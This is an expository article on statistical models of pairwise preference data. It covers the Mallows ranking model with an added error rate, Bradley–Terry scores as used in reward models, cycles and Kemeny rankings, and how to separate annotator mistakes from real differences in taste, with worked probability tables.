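# Modelling contradictory pairwise human preferences as a latent ranking observed with an error rate

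## Pairwise comparisons, contradictions and the two ways to model them

A pairwise comparison is one person's report that she prefers one item to another. The items may be sounds, paintings or two answers from a chatbot, and "prefers" covers any judgement about which item has more of some quality, such as which of two photographs shows the older face. Researchers collect thousands of comparisons to rank all the items from best to worst or to give each a score. Bradley, one of the statisticians who shaped the field, lists food technology, marketing research and sport as the main areas of use in his overview *Paired Comparisons*. Training AI systems is a newer use and now a large one.

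People who make many comparisons tend to contradict themselves. An annotator (the usual word in AI research for the person doing the comparing) may prefer A to B, B to C, and then C to A, and no ranking of the three items fits all of her answers. Statisticians can assume she has a consistent ranking in mind but sometimes misreports it. Or they can give each item a score and treat each answer as random, with probabilities that depend on the difference between the two items' scores. AI developers mostly use scores. The hidden-ranking approach is less familiar to them, but unlike scoring, it separates what a person prefers from the mistakes she makes in reporting it.

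### Why ask about pairs

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) found that people made fewer errors when they compared two items directly than when they scored each one, even though scores can carry more information and can be converted into comparisons afterwards. The researchers gave each of seven tasks to 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and randomly assigned each worker either to type in numbers or to pick the larger of two. They then converted the typed numbers into comparisons and counted the wrong ones. Direct comparison had the lower error rate in all seven tasks. For distances between cities, 17% of direct comparisons were wrong, against 46% of the converted ones; for the areas of circles, the figures were 6% and 18%. The gap shrank to 29% against 31% for advertising taglines, where there is no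 right answer and "wrong" means that workers disagreed with each other. Comparing was also quicker, at 84 seconds against 305 for the cities, though some of that difference may reflect fewer answers, since the comparison version put the questions in pairs.

Shah and colleagues' explanation is that people compare items directly, rather than scoring each one and checking which score is higher. They therefore don't have to decide what a score of 70 means, which annotators decide differently when they rate items. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts both compare and rate the same 150 Chinese paintings. On a coefficient from 0 to 1, agreement between the experts' rankings was 0.795 when the rankings came from comparisons and 0.697 when they came from ratings on a five-point scale. Each expert made far more comparisons than ratings, which would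 favour the comparisons, but agreement was still higher for comparisons when Zhao and colleagues equalised the number of judgements.

Pairwise comparisons do not measure absolute quality. An annotator can order ten bad paintings perfectly without revealing that they are bad, so Zhao and colleagues used ratings to fix the scale. Ratings can also be cheaper to collect. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) treats comparisons as most useful late in a search, for ordering contenders that ratings have already picked out. Comparing does not always save time, either. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight participants who matched captions to images were not significantly faster when comparing, although they found it more natural and less ambiguous.

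*Peering Through Preferences* (2023), a study of feedback on language models, collected scores for responses shown one at a time and, in another round, side by side. The orders implied by the two sets of scores disagreed in 58% of 500 cases. The study attributes this to annotators attending to different qualities when they see two responses together. If so, the act of comparing partly shapes the preference, and any model that assumes a fixed hidden preference is a simplification.

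Asking for a full ranking would avoid contradictions, since a list cannot put A above B, B above C and C above A. But to produce one, a person has to keep all the items in mind at once. In *A Bayesian Mallows Approach to Non-Transitive Pair Comparison Data*, Crispino, Arjas and colleagues (2017) used twelve abstract electronic sounds that listeners could not realistically compare all at once, all derived from the recorded movement of a cellist's bow. They asked 46 listeners which of two sounds more strongly evoked human physical movement. Each listener heard 30 of the 66 possible pairs, picked at random, and had to choose one sound from each pair without going back to check earlier answers. Thirty-seven of the 46 listeners contradicted themselves.

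### Cycles, compatible answers and transitive closure

Preferences are transitive if anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A ranking is transitive because it puts the items in a line. A cycle is a set of comparisons that no ranking can satisfy, and the smallest involves three items, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Three items make three pairs, so there are eight possible sets of answers. Six match the six possible rankings, and the other two are cycles, one in each direction. An annotator who tossed a coin for every answer would therefore produce a cycle a quarter of the time.

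Comparisons are mutually compatible when at least one ranking satisfies all of them, and usually several do. Crispino and colleagues give an example with five items, here lettered A to E. An annotator prefers E to each of the others, and also B to A, C to B, and A to C. The last three answers form a cycle. Without the answer "A over C", the remaining six are compatible, and they imply an unreported preference for C over A, because C beats B and B beats A. Adding every such implied comparison to the reported ones gives the transitive closure of the set. In this example, it leaves four possible rankings. E comes first, followed by C, B and A in that order, and D can take any position below E.

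Earlier methods for this kind of data computed the closure and then averaged over the rankings that fit it. A single slip among 30 answers is enough to make this fail. With "A over C" put back, the implied comparisons include both C over A and A over C, so no ranking fits them.

There is another kind of cycle, which needs no slip by anyone. Suppose three people hold these rankings:

- the first prefers A to B to C;
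- the second prefers B to C to A;
- the third prefers C to A to B.

Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so the majority preference forms a cycle. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) credits the discovery to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, for three or more people with randomly drawn preferences, the probability of at least one majority cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses being compared grows. Real preferences are not random draws, so this result does not predict whether a particular dataset will contain a cycle.

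Crispino and colleagues model only contradictions within one annotator's answers. This restriction matters because an error rate could explain the 37 listeners' contradictions, but not the contradiction among Condorcet's three voters, none of whom made an error. If a dataset doesn't record who gave each answer, there is no direct way to tell the two cases apart.

### Rankings, distances and the Mallows model

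Reasoning about hidden rankings requires a way to measure how far apart two rankings are. A ranking r of n items is a permutation of the numbers 1 to n, where r_i is the position of item i and position 1 is the best. If someone puts B first, C second and A third, then r_A = 3, r_B = 1 and r_C = 2. There are n! rankings of n items, so the twelve sounds have 479,001,600 possible rankings.

The Kendall distance d between two rankings is the number of item pairs that they order differently. For example, the distance between A, B, C and B, C, A is 2, because A is above both B and C in the first ranking but below both in the second, while B is above C in both rankings. The maximum distance is n(n−1)/2 for n items, which is 3 for three items. The distance also equals the smallest number of swaps between neighbours that turns one ranking into the other.

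The Mallows model uses this distance to describe a population of rankings. It has two parameters. The group ranking ρ is the central order, and the precision α sets how tightly individual rankings cluster around it:

P(r) ∝ exp(−α d(r, ρ))

Each additional pair that a ranking orders differently from ρ multiplies the ranking's probability by φ = exp(−α), which some papers call the dispersion. When α is 0, φ is 1 and all rankings are equally likely. As α grows, the probability concentrates on ρ. For three items with the group ranking A, B, C and φ = ½ (α ≈ 0.69), the six rankings have the following probabilities.

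| Ranking | Distance from A, B, C | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 38.1% |
| A, C, B | 1 | 19.0% |
| B, A, C | 1 | 19.0% |
| B, C, A | 2 | 9.5% |
| C, A, B | 2 | 9.5% |
| C, B, A | 3 | 4.8% |

The statistician Colin Mallows derived the model from pairwise comparisons and published it in 1957. *Sequential Rank and Preference Learning with the Bayesian Mallows Model* (Sørensen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) restates his general formula, which has a simple special case. Suppose a person orders each pair independently and agrees with ρ with the same probability p > ½ for every pair. A ranking that differs from ρ on d pairs then has a weight proportional to ((1−p)/p)^d, which equals exp(−αd) with α = log(p/(1−p)). The table above corresponds to p = ⅔. Independent answers can form a cycle, so the derivation keeps only the sets of answers that make a ranking.

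The Mallows model alone gives a self-contradicting annotator probability zero. Crispino and colleagues allow cycles by adding a second layer. Each annotator has a personal ranking r, drawn from the Mallows distribution around ρ, and each answer reverses the order of that pair in r with a small probability, the error rate ε. The first layer represents differences of opinion between annotators, and the second represents mistakes by a single annotator. Alimohammadi and Asgari, in *Mallows Model with Learned Distance Metrics*, instead describe the observed rankings as noisy perturbations of the central one. That reading is natural when there is one true order to find, as in a race, but for matters of taste it would mean counting every minority opinion as noise.

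Crispino and colleagues divide α by the number of items, so their values are not comparable with those in the formula above. For their sounds, they also replaced the Kendall distance with the footrule, which adds up how many places each item has moved. The choice of distance can change the result considerably. If two rankings of five films are identical except that the first and last films are swapped, they disagree on seven of ten pairs, but a distance that counts swaps between any two positions puts them one step apart. Crispino and colleagues consider that kind of distance better suited to genomes than to preferences.

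### Scores, reward models and the Bradley–Terry formula

Learning from human feedback took its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). People watched pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and chose the better clip. The researchers then trained a neural network, the reward model, to give the preferred clips higher scores, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the robot or game player to earn high scores. The reward model stood in for the human judges, who could not have watched everything and gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions. With language models, people compare alternative responses to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three basic steps: train a model to follow instructions, collect comparisons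 and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against that reward model. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the language model close to where it started. A popular alternative, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. It uses the same formula for the probability that a person prefers one response to another, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) shows.

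That formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which Ernst Zermelo had already proposed in 1929 for the results of a chess tournament. Each item i has a score s_i, and the probability that an annotator prefers i to j is

P(i over j) = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_i) + exp(s_j)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same constant to all of them changes nothing. With equal scores, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. In a reward model, a neural network computes the score from the prompt and the response. The network is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises the average of −log σ(Δ), where the reward gap Δ is the chosen response's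 score minus the rejected one's, and σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)). Annotators often supply more information than this loss uses. Lambert describes interfaces with five or eight grades of preference, from "much better" on one side to "much better" on the other, and notes that developers commonly reduce the grades to a simple choice between the two responses before training.

Suppose that, in the hidden-ranking model, an annotator's personal ranking is A, B, C and her error rate is 10%. She will report B over A one time in ten, and C over A just as often, even though A and C are at opposite ends of her ranking. If the same items have Bradley–Terry scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of "B over A" is 27% and the probability of "C over A" is only 12%. In the hidden-ranking model, "C over A" is a mistake because it contradicts the annotator's actual ranking. In the score model, it is only an improbable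 answer, and it would be less improbable if the scores were closer. Cycles can occur under either model.

The two models also differ in whose preferences they describe. The ranking model keeps a separate order for each annotator, while the standard Bradley–Terry model has one set of scores for everybody. Crispino and colleagues point out that fitting the Bradley–Terry model in effect merges all the answers, regardless of who gave them. One listener's mistake then looks the same as a real difference in taste between two listeners.

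AI developers have a practical reason to accept that loss. A ranking covers only a fixed list of items, but a language model can produce any number of responses that no annotator has seen. A reward model can score these responses because it computes the score from the text.

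## How independent mistakes produce contradictory answers

In the error layer that Crispino and colleagues added to the Mallows model, each answer contradicts the annotator's personal ranking r with probability ε. This probability is the same for every pair, and a mistake on one pair doesn't change the chance of a mistake on another. They call this the Bernoulli model, after the statistical term for a yes-or-no event with a fixed probability.

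Crispino and colleagues give several reasons for such mistakes. An annotator discovers her ranking only gradually, as she compares the pairs, and finds it increasingly hard to remember how she ordered earlier items. She may also lose concentration or write down the wrong answer. A constant error rate fits some of these reasons better than others. Writing down the wrong answer could plausibly happen at any time, but memory failures should become more common towards the end of a session, and a tired annotator probably makes several mistakes close together. Crispino and colleagues also tried a version of the model in which similar items are easier to confuse, but a constant rate is the simplest place to start.

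A mistake does not always produce a contradiction. Suppose the annotator ranks A above B and B above C, has an error rate of 10%, and compares all three pairs. Her three answers can combine in eight ways.

| Pairs she reverses | Her answers form | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| none | the ranking A, B, C | 0.729 |
| A–B | the ranking B, A, C | 0.081 |
| B–C | the ranking A, C, B | 0.081 |
| A–C | a cycle | 0.081 |
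| A–B and A–C | the ranking B, C, A | 0.009 |
| B–C and A–C | the ranking C, A, B | 0.009 |
| A–B and B–C | a cycle | 0.009 |
| all three | the ranking C, B, A | 0.001 |

One cycle requires one mistake, on the pair furthest apart in the ranking, and the other requires two. The probability of getting either cycle is ε(1−ε)² + ε²(1−ε), which simplifies to ε(1−ε). This is 9% at an error rate of 10% and 25% at an error rate of 50%, where the answers are equivalent to coin tosses.

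The annotator makes at least one mistake 27% of the time, and about two thirds of the results that contain a mistake form a consistent ranking that differs from hers. A count of cycles therefore understates the number of mistakes, and the nine listeners who never contradicted themselves in the sound experiment may still have made some. With an error rate of 10%, a listener who answers 30 questions makes three mistakes on average and has a 4% chance of making none.

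### The likelihood of a set of answers

A statistician sees the answers but not the ranking, and has to reason backwards. For each candidate ranking r, she calculates the likelihood, which is the probability that an annotator with that ranking would have given exactly these answers. Suppose there are M answers and r contradicts V of them. If r is the annotator's true ranking, those V violations are her mistakes, each with probability ε, and the other M − V answers are correct, each with probability 1 − ε. The mistakes are independent, so the probabilities multiply:

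P(answers | r, ε) = ε^V (1−ε)^(M−V) = (ε/(1−ε))^V (1−ε)^M

The second form is more useful because (1−ε)^M is the same for every ranking and only V differs. Each additional violation multiplies the likelihood by ε/(1−ε), which is 1/9 at an error rate of 10%. A listener's 30 answers are therefore 9³ = 729 times as likely under a ranking that contradicts two of them as under one that contradicts five. At an error rate of 1%, each violation divides the likelihood by 99, and at 40% by only 1.5.

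### Why the error rate lies below one half

At ε = ½, the factor ε/(1−ε) equals 1, so violations don't lower a ranking's likelihood. Every ranking then has the same likelihood, however many answers there are. *Inference of rankings planted in random tournaments* (Kunisky, Spielman and Yu, 2024) studies the same error model for a single hidden ranking and also finds that the data contain no information about the ranking when each answer is right exactly half the time.

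When ε is above one half, the factor exceeds 1, and the best ranking is the one that contradicts the most answers. An annotator might have misread the question and picked the worse item each time, but we could never detect this from the answers. Reversing a ranking swaps its violations and agreements, so an annotator with the ranking A, B, C and an error rate of 10% gives any set of answers with the same probability as one with the ranking C, B, A and an error rate of 90%. Adding more annotators doesn't help, because reversing all their rankings together leaves the Kendall distances between them unchanged. Crispino and colleagues restrict ε to values below one half mainly for this reason.

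The lower limit, ε = 0, causes a different problem. A ranking then has likelihood 1 if it satisfies every answer and 0 otherwise. No ranking satisfies a cycle, so a single cycle gives every ranking a likelihood of zero, and the data are impossible under the model. The earlier methods based on transitive closure failed in this way. Sørensen and colleagues set ε to zero only to restrict the model to mutually compatible answers. Any positive ε makes a cycle possible.

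### What the model infers from a cycle

Suppose an annotator with a known error rate of 10% reports A over B, B over C, and C over A. If the statistician considers all six rankings equally probable before seeing her answers (a uniform prior), Bayes' rule gives each ranking's posterior probability, its probability given the answers, as its likelihood divided by the sum of all six likelihoods.

| Ranking | Answers it contradicts | Likelihood | Posterior probability |
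|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | C over A | 0.081 | 0.30 |
| B, C, A | A over B | 0.081 | 0.30 |
| C, A, B | B over C | 0.081 | 0.30 |
| A, C, B | B over C, C over A | 0.009 | 0.033 |
| B, A, C | A over B, C over A | 0.009 | 0.033 |
| C, B, A | A over B, B over C | 0.009 | 0.033 |

Under the model, the annotator probably made one mistake, but each of her three answers is equally likely to be the wrong one. If she had reported only "A over B", the probability that she really prefers A to B would be 90%. After the full cycle it is 63%, the total probability of the three rankings that place A above B. Lowering the assumed error rate to 1% raises this only to 66%, because the three most probable rankings remain tied and one of them places B above A.

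In Crispino and colleagues' five-item example, the annotator prefers E to A, B, C and D, and the other three answers form a cycle: B over A, C over B, and A over C. Dropping "A over C" left four possible rankings, but there was no particular reason to drop that answer rather than one of the other two. The error model doesn't require dropping any of them. Every ranking contradicts at least one answer, and 12 of the 120 rankings contradict only one. All 12 begin with E, put A, B and C in one of three orders, and place D anywhere below E.

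Crispino and colleagues use the example to show what happens when an algorithm slightly changes a candidate ranking. The ranking E, D, C, B, A contradicts one answer, "A over C". Swapping C and D leaves the likelihood unchanged because the annotator never compared them. Swapping D and E contradicts a second answer, "E over D", so at an error rate of 10% the likelihood falls from 0.053 to 0.0059.

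With a uniform prior and the same error rate, the twelve best rankings share 80% of the posterior probability, and the 24 rankings with two violations share another 18%. The probability that the annotator really prefers E to D is 97%, compared with 90% if that were her only answer. She also chose E over A, B and C, so E is probably near the top of her ranking and therefore above D. Each answer in the cycle has a 63% probability of being right, as in the three-item case. Some answers are therefore much more likely to be right than others, even though the model assumes the same error rate for all seven.

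### From independent mistakes to the Mallows model

Mallows derived his distribution from the same independent mistakes by keeping only the sets of answers that form a ranking. In *Effective Sampling and Learning for Mallows Models with Pairwise-Preference Data*, Lu and Boutilier (2014) describe a judge who compares every pair of items and, with probability ε for each pair, reverses their order in a reference ranking. If the answers contain a cycle, the judge discards them all and starts again.

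With n items there are N = n(n−1)/2 pairs, and a ranking that differs from the reference ranking on d of them comes up with probability

ε^d (1−ε)^(N−d) = (1−ε)^N φ^d, where φ = ε/(1−ε)

Discarding the sets of answers that contain cycles divides every ranking's probability by the same total. This gives the Mallows model with the Kendall distance and dispersion φ. For an error rate of 10%, φ is 1/9.

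Lu and Boutilier also give the total itself, the share of the judge's attempts that end in a ranking:

(1−ε)^N × (1+φ)(1+φ+φ²)…(1+φ+…+φ^(n−1))

For three items and an error rate of 10%, this equals 0.729 × 10/9 × 91/81 = 0.91, which matches the 9% rate of cycles in the first table. The share falls quickly as the number of items grows, to 55% for five items and 12% for eight. For the twelve sounds it is 0.34%, so the judge would need about 290 attempts to produce one consistent set of 66 answers. Braverman and Mossel (2009) show in *Sorting from Noisy Information* that the share shrinks exponentially with the square of the number of items.

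Crispino and colleagues' error layer follows this procedure, but it uses the annotator's own ranking as the reference and keeps any cycles in her answers instead of discarding them and starting again. She doesn't have to compare every pair, since the likelihood formula works for any number of answers. Lu and Boutilier also allow missing pairs in their method for learning from comparisons, but they assume that each person's answers contain no cycles and leave noisy answers to future work.

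### What the filter changes

Discarding cycles changes how often some mistakes appear in the remaining data. Without the filter, the annotator with the ranking A, B, C reports C over A 10% of the time. She most often does this by reversing only that pair, which has probability 0.081 and produces a cycle, so the filter removes it. The other three ways have a total probability of 0.019, which is 2.1% of the 0.91 that passes the filter. The error rate for A–B stays at exactly 10%. Among the answers with B over A, the filter removes only the case in which she reverses A–B and B–C but not A–C, which has probability 0.009, and this leaves 0.091 of the 0.91.

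*Preference-Based Rank Elicitation using Statistical Models* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and Szörényi, 2014) restates a formula from Mallows for the probability of a reversal between two items any distance apart. The last column shows its values for φ = 1/9.

| Places apart in the reference ranking | Reversed without the filter | Reversed under the Mallows model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 2.1% |
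| 3 | 10% | 0.35% |

A ranking reverses two neighbouring items with probability φ/(1+φ) = ε, however many items there are. For items further apart, the probability drops steeply, because a ranking that reverses them must also reverse at least one further pair for each item in between. The consistency requirement alone makes large reversals rare, since the judge finds close items no harder to compare than distant ones.

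Both kinds of reversal occur in Crispino and colleagues' model. If the first layer uses the Kendall distance, two annotators will often disagree about items that are neighbours in the group ranking and rarely about items at opposite ends. Within one annotator's answers, though, large reversals are as common as small ones. That is reasonable if most mistakes come from ticking the wrong box, but less so if they come from hesitating between two similar sounds.

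The filter also reduces the number of reversed pairs. With twelve items and an error rate of 10%, the unfiltered answers reverse an average of 6.6 of the 66 pairs, while a ranking from the Mallows model with φ = 1/9 reverses only 1.3. Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy (2024), in *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives*, show that for any fixed φ below 1, the expected share of reversed pairs shrinks towards zero as the number of items grows. Without the filter, it stays at ε. An error rate of 10% and a dispersion of 1/9 therefore describe very different degrees of disagreement in a long list, even though both models start from the same independent random errors.

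With twelve items, the best item keeps first place in 89% of the rankings that the Mallows model produces. Without the filter, it wins all eleven of its comparisons only 31% of the time. It might still win more comparisons than any other item, but Braverman and Mossel note that the probability of this falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of items.

### The ranking with the fewest violations

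Now suppose that all annotators share one ranking, so they disagree only when someone makes a mistake. This is a common assumption when the question has a right answer, such as which of two cities is further away. *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (2012) describes such a setting. Several voters judge each pair, and each voter agrees with the true ranking with the same fixed probability. Different pairs may have different voters.

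The likelihood formula still applies, with M and V now counting everybody's answers. Since ε/(1−ε) is less than 1, the ranking with the fewest violations has the highest likelihood. Finding this ranking doesn't require knowing the error rate, because ε affects only how much its likelihood exceeds that of the other rankings.

According to *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025), Condorcet proposed the fixed-probability model in 1785 and solved it for two and three alternatives, and Young extended the solution to any number in 1995. Young's solution is the method Kemeny had proposed in 1959 for combining votes, which chooses the ranking with the smallest total Kendall distance to the voters' rankings. When each voter submits a full ranking, that total is the number of violations. Kemeny justified the method differently, by properties that a fair voting method should have rather than by a theory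 of mistakes, as Lu and Boutilier explain.

The filter doesn't change which ranking is most likely. *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (2026) notes that the Kemeny ranking is also the most likely central ranking under the Mallows model. The filtered likelihood has a more complicated constant, but that constant doesn't depend on the ranking either.

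Computer scientists call this task the minimum feedback arc set problem. Each item is a point, and each answer is an arrow from the preferred item to the other. A cycle in the answers is a loop of arrows, and the task is to find the smallest set of arrows whose removal breaks every loop. At least one ranking agrees with all the remaining arrows, and any such ranking contradicts only the removed ones. If several annotators gave the same answer, its arrow counts once for each of them. Kunisky and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

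The equivalence depends on every answer having the same error rate. Braverman and Mossel also consider answers that differ in reliability. Each answer then has a weight equal to the logarithm of the odds that it is right, log((1−ε)/ε), where ε is its error rate. The best ranking is the one that minimizes the total weight of the answers it contradicts. One answer with an error rate of 1% outweighs two with error rates of 10%, since log 99 ≈ 4.6 and 2 × log 9 ≈ 4.4.

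Several rankings can tie for best. The three-item cycle has three Kemeny rankings, and the five-item example has twelve. If a program returns only one of them, its user can't tell from the output that others fit equally well, but the posterior probabilities show the tie.

Annotators can contradict each other without making mistakes if their rankings differ. Condorcet's three voters had the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. If each voter compares all three pairs without mistakes, they give nine answers in total. Each of the voters' rankings contradicts four of these answers, and each of the other three possible rankings contradicts five. With a uniform prior and an error rate of 10%, the posterior probabilities are 0.30 for each of the voters' rankings and 0.033 for each of the others, the same as for the single annotator who contradicted herself. A model that assumes a shared ranking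 must count at least four of the nine answers as mistakes, even though the voters made none. A model that gives each voter a personal ranking can explain all nine answers without mistakes.

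## How the likelihood weighs a person's answers against the group's ranking

If each annotator has her own ranking, annotators can disagree without anyone making a mistake. But if all personal rankings are equally probable, other people's answers don't help to infer hers, and a three-item cycle in her answers leaves three rankings tied. The Mallows layer makes a personal ranking less probable the further it is from the group ranking ρ, so a statistician can use the other annotators' preferences to judge which of her answers was probably a mistake.

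### The two-layer likelihood

Suppose annotator j gives M_j answers and a ranking r contradicts V_j(r) of them. For a given group ranking, precision and error rate, Sørensen and colleagues write the probability of everybody's answers as

P(all answers | ρ, α, ε) = ∏_j Σ_r [exp(−α d(r, ρ)) / Z(α)] × (ε/(1−ε))^(V_j(r)) × (1−ε)^(M_j)

The factor in square brackets is the Mallows probability that a member of the group has the ranking r. Z(α) is the sum of exp(−α d(r, ρ)) over all n! rankings, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to 1. With three items, the Kendall distance and α = 1, Z(α) is 2.06. The product of the other two factors is the likelihood of her answers under the error model.

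Nobody observes r, so the formula sums over every ranking the annotator might have, which gives a marginal likelihood. It then multiplies these likelihoods across annotators, who answer independently. Because the sum is inside the product, each annotator can have a different ranking. If the sum were outside, all annotators would have to share one.

To compare candidate rankings for a single annotator, we can take logarithms and drop everything that is the same for all of them. What remains is a score:

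score(r) = −α d(r, ρ) − V log((1−ε)/ε)

A ranking's score falls by α for each unit of distance from the group ranking and by log((1−ε)/ε) for each of the annotator's answers it contradicts. The difference between two rankings' scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their posterior probabilities. Crispino and colleagues' algorithm uses this difference to decide whether to replace an annotator's current candidate ranking with a new one.

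With the Kendall distance, both terms count pairs, so we can compare their penalties per pair directly. The last column below shows how many more pairs a ranking must order the same way as ρ, at α = 1, to offset one extra violation.

| Error rate ε | Price of one violation | Pairs needed to outweigh it at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.94 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 1 |

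### The cycle again, with a group behind it

Suppose an annotator reports A over B, B over C, and C over A, and her group has the ranking A > B > C, precision α = 1, and error rate ε = 0.1.

| Ranking | Distance from A, B, C | Violations | Score | Posterior without a group | Posterior with the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | −2.20 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 1 | −4.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
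| C, A, B | 2 | 1 | −4.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 2 | −5.39 | 0.033 | 0.030 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 2 | −5.39 | 0.033 | 0.030 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 2 | −7.39 | 0.033 | 0.004 |

The group's ranking breaks the three-way tie between her answers, each of which would otherwise have a 63% chance of being right. "A over B" and "B over C" each have an 87% chance, and "C over A" has only a 20% chance, so "C over A" is probably the mistake. We also learn something about her from the cycle, even though it contradicts itself, because two of her three answers support the ranking A, B, C, which had a probability of 49% under the Mallows model before she answered.

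The same mechanism works against people with unusual tastes. Suppose another member of this group reports only "C over A". Without the group, the probability that she really prefers C would be 90%, but here it is 62%. If she reports C over B, B over A, and C over A, her answers are consistent, but the ranking C, B, A has a posterior probability of only 55%, compared with 80% without the group. She would have to give more answers than a typical member for her ranking to reach the same posterior probability. Favouring the group's ranking is reasonable when we know little about her, but it biases the estimated personal rankings towards the majority.

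### What happens at the extremes

As ε approaches zero, the penalty for a violation grows without limit while α stays the same. Only the rankings with the fewest violations keep any probability, and the group ranking determines how it is divided among them. In the example, the posterior probability of A, B, C rises to 79%, and the other two rankings with one violation share the rest. As ε approaches one half, the penalty falls to zero, so her answers lose their effect and the probability of A, B, C returns to the 49% it had before she gave any.

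When α is close to zero, the model barely penalizes personal rankings for differing from the group's ranking ρ. It treats each annotator separately again, and the data contain almost no information about ρ, because ρ hardly affects anyone's answers. When α is very large, all personal rankings coincide with ρ, and the model becomes the single-ranking model, in which every disagreement is a mistake.

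A researcher may want to recover one correct ranking from noisy reports or to describe a population of people who really do differ. Lu and Boutilier distinguish these two purposes, which correspond roughly to large and moderate values of α, respectively. The two-layer model covers both cases and estimates α from the data, but this works only if the data make it possible to distinguish differences between people from mistakes.

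### How the error rate and the precision imitate each other

Suppose item i is above item j in the group ranking, and let π be the Mallows probability that a member's personal ranking also puts i above j. She reports "i over j" if she holds that order and makes no mistake, or if she holds the opposite order and does make one:

P(i over j) = (1−ε)π + ε(1−π) = ε + (1−2ε)π

With only two items and one answer from each person, the data provide a single number, the share of people who chose i. Infinitely many combinations of ε and π produce the same share. If 90% chose i, it could be that everyone prefers i and one in ten answered wrongly by mistake, or that nobody made a mistake and one in ten prefers j.

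Longer lists provide more information, because π depends on how far apart the items are. Mao and Wu (2020), in *Learning Mixtures of Permutations*, quote Mallows's formula for two items that are k places apart in ρ:

π = (k+1)/(1−φ^(k+1)) − k/(1−φ^k)

For neighbouring items, this equals 1/(1+φ). The table compares three settings chosen so that 90% of answers about neighbouring items agree with the group ranking. In the first, everyone has the same ranking, so all disagreement comes from error. In the last, people make no mistakes and disagree only because their rankings differ.

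| | ε = 0.1, φ = 0 | ε = 0.05, φ = 1/17 | ε = 0, φ = 1/9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with ρ, neighbours | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement with ρ, two places apart | 90% | 94.4% | 97.9% |
| Agreement with ρ, three places apart | 90% | 94.9% | 99.6% |
| Cycles when one person compares three items | 9% | 4.75% | none |

As items get further apart in the ranking, π approaches 1 and agreement levels off at 1 − ε. So in principle, a statistician could estimate the error rate from the most distant pairs and the precision from neighbouring pairs, even if each person had answered only once.

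That method relies heavily on the assumption of a constant error rate. If everyone had the same ranking but mixed up similar items more often, with error rates of 10% for neighbours, 2.1% for items two places apart and 0.35% for items three places apart, their agreement rates would exactly match those in the last column, where nobody makes mistakes. With only one answer per person, no amount of data could distinguish the two populations. With several answers per person, they would differ, because 2.7% of people who compare three consecutive items would produce a cycle in the population that makes mistakes, and nobody would in the other.

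Within-person contradictions are better evidence because their overall probability doesn't depend on α. With a constant error rate, the probability of a three-item cycle is ε(1−ε) for every personal ranking, so the group's ranking affects only the cycle's direction. In the example with α = 1 and ε = 0.1, the cycle "A over B, B over C, C over A" has a probability of 5.3% and the reverse cycle 3.7%, which add up to ε(1−ε) = 9%.

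### What to ask each annotator

Anyone who wants to separate mistakes from differences in taste should therefore collect several answers from each person and record who gave them. The questions also have to overlap, because someone who compares A with B, C with D, and E with F cannot contradict herself, even if some of her answers are mistakes.

Overlap depends strongly on the design. A listener in Crispino and colleagues' experiment, who heard 30 of the 66 pairs at random, compared all three pairs in about 20 triples of sounds on average. With only ten random pairs, the average would have been 0.6 triples. Ten questions can instead cover every pair among five sounds, which gives ten complete triples, but the listener then provides no direct information about the other seven sounds. Giving different people different sets of five would at least spread the coverage.

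Repeating a question is another way to create overlap. If mistakes are independent, one person contradicts her own earlier answer with probability 2ε(1−ε). Two people drawn from the group disagree about the same pair with probability

2ε(1−ε) + 2(1−2ε)² π(1−π)

The second term comes from differences between people, and it disappears if everyone orders the pair the same way. At ε = 0.1 with a shared ranking, two people disagree about a pair 18% of the time, and one person asked twice disagrees with herself equally often. With φ = 1/9 and no mistakes, two people still disagree about neighbouring items 18% of the time, but nobody disagrees with herself. The weakness of repeating pairs is that an annotator who remembers her first answer may repeat it, mistake included, which makes the error rate look too low. Crispino and colleagues did not repeat any pairs.

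A forced choice can also make the comparison less clear. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether disagreement reflects lasting differences between people, responses other than a strict preference that the forced choice hides, or both. An annotator who is indifferent between two sounds but must pick one might answer at random. Under the ranking model, she has a strict order, so about half of those answers would count as mistakes.

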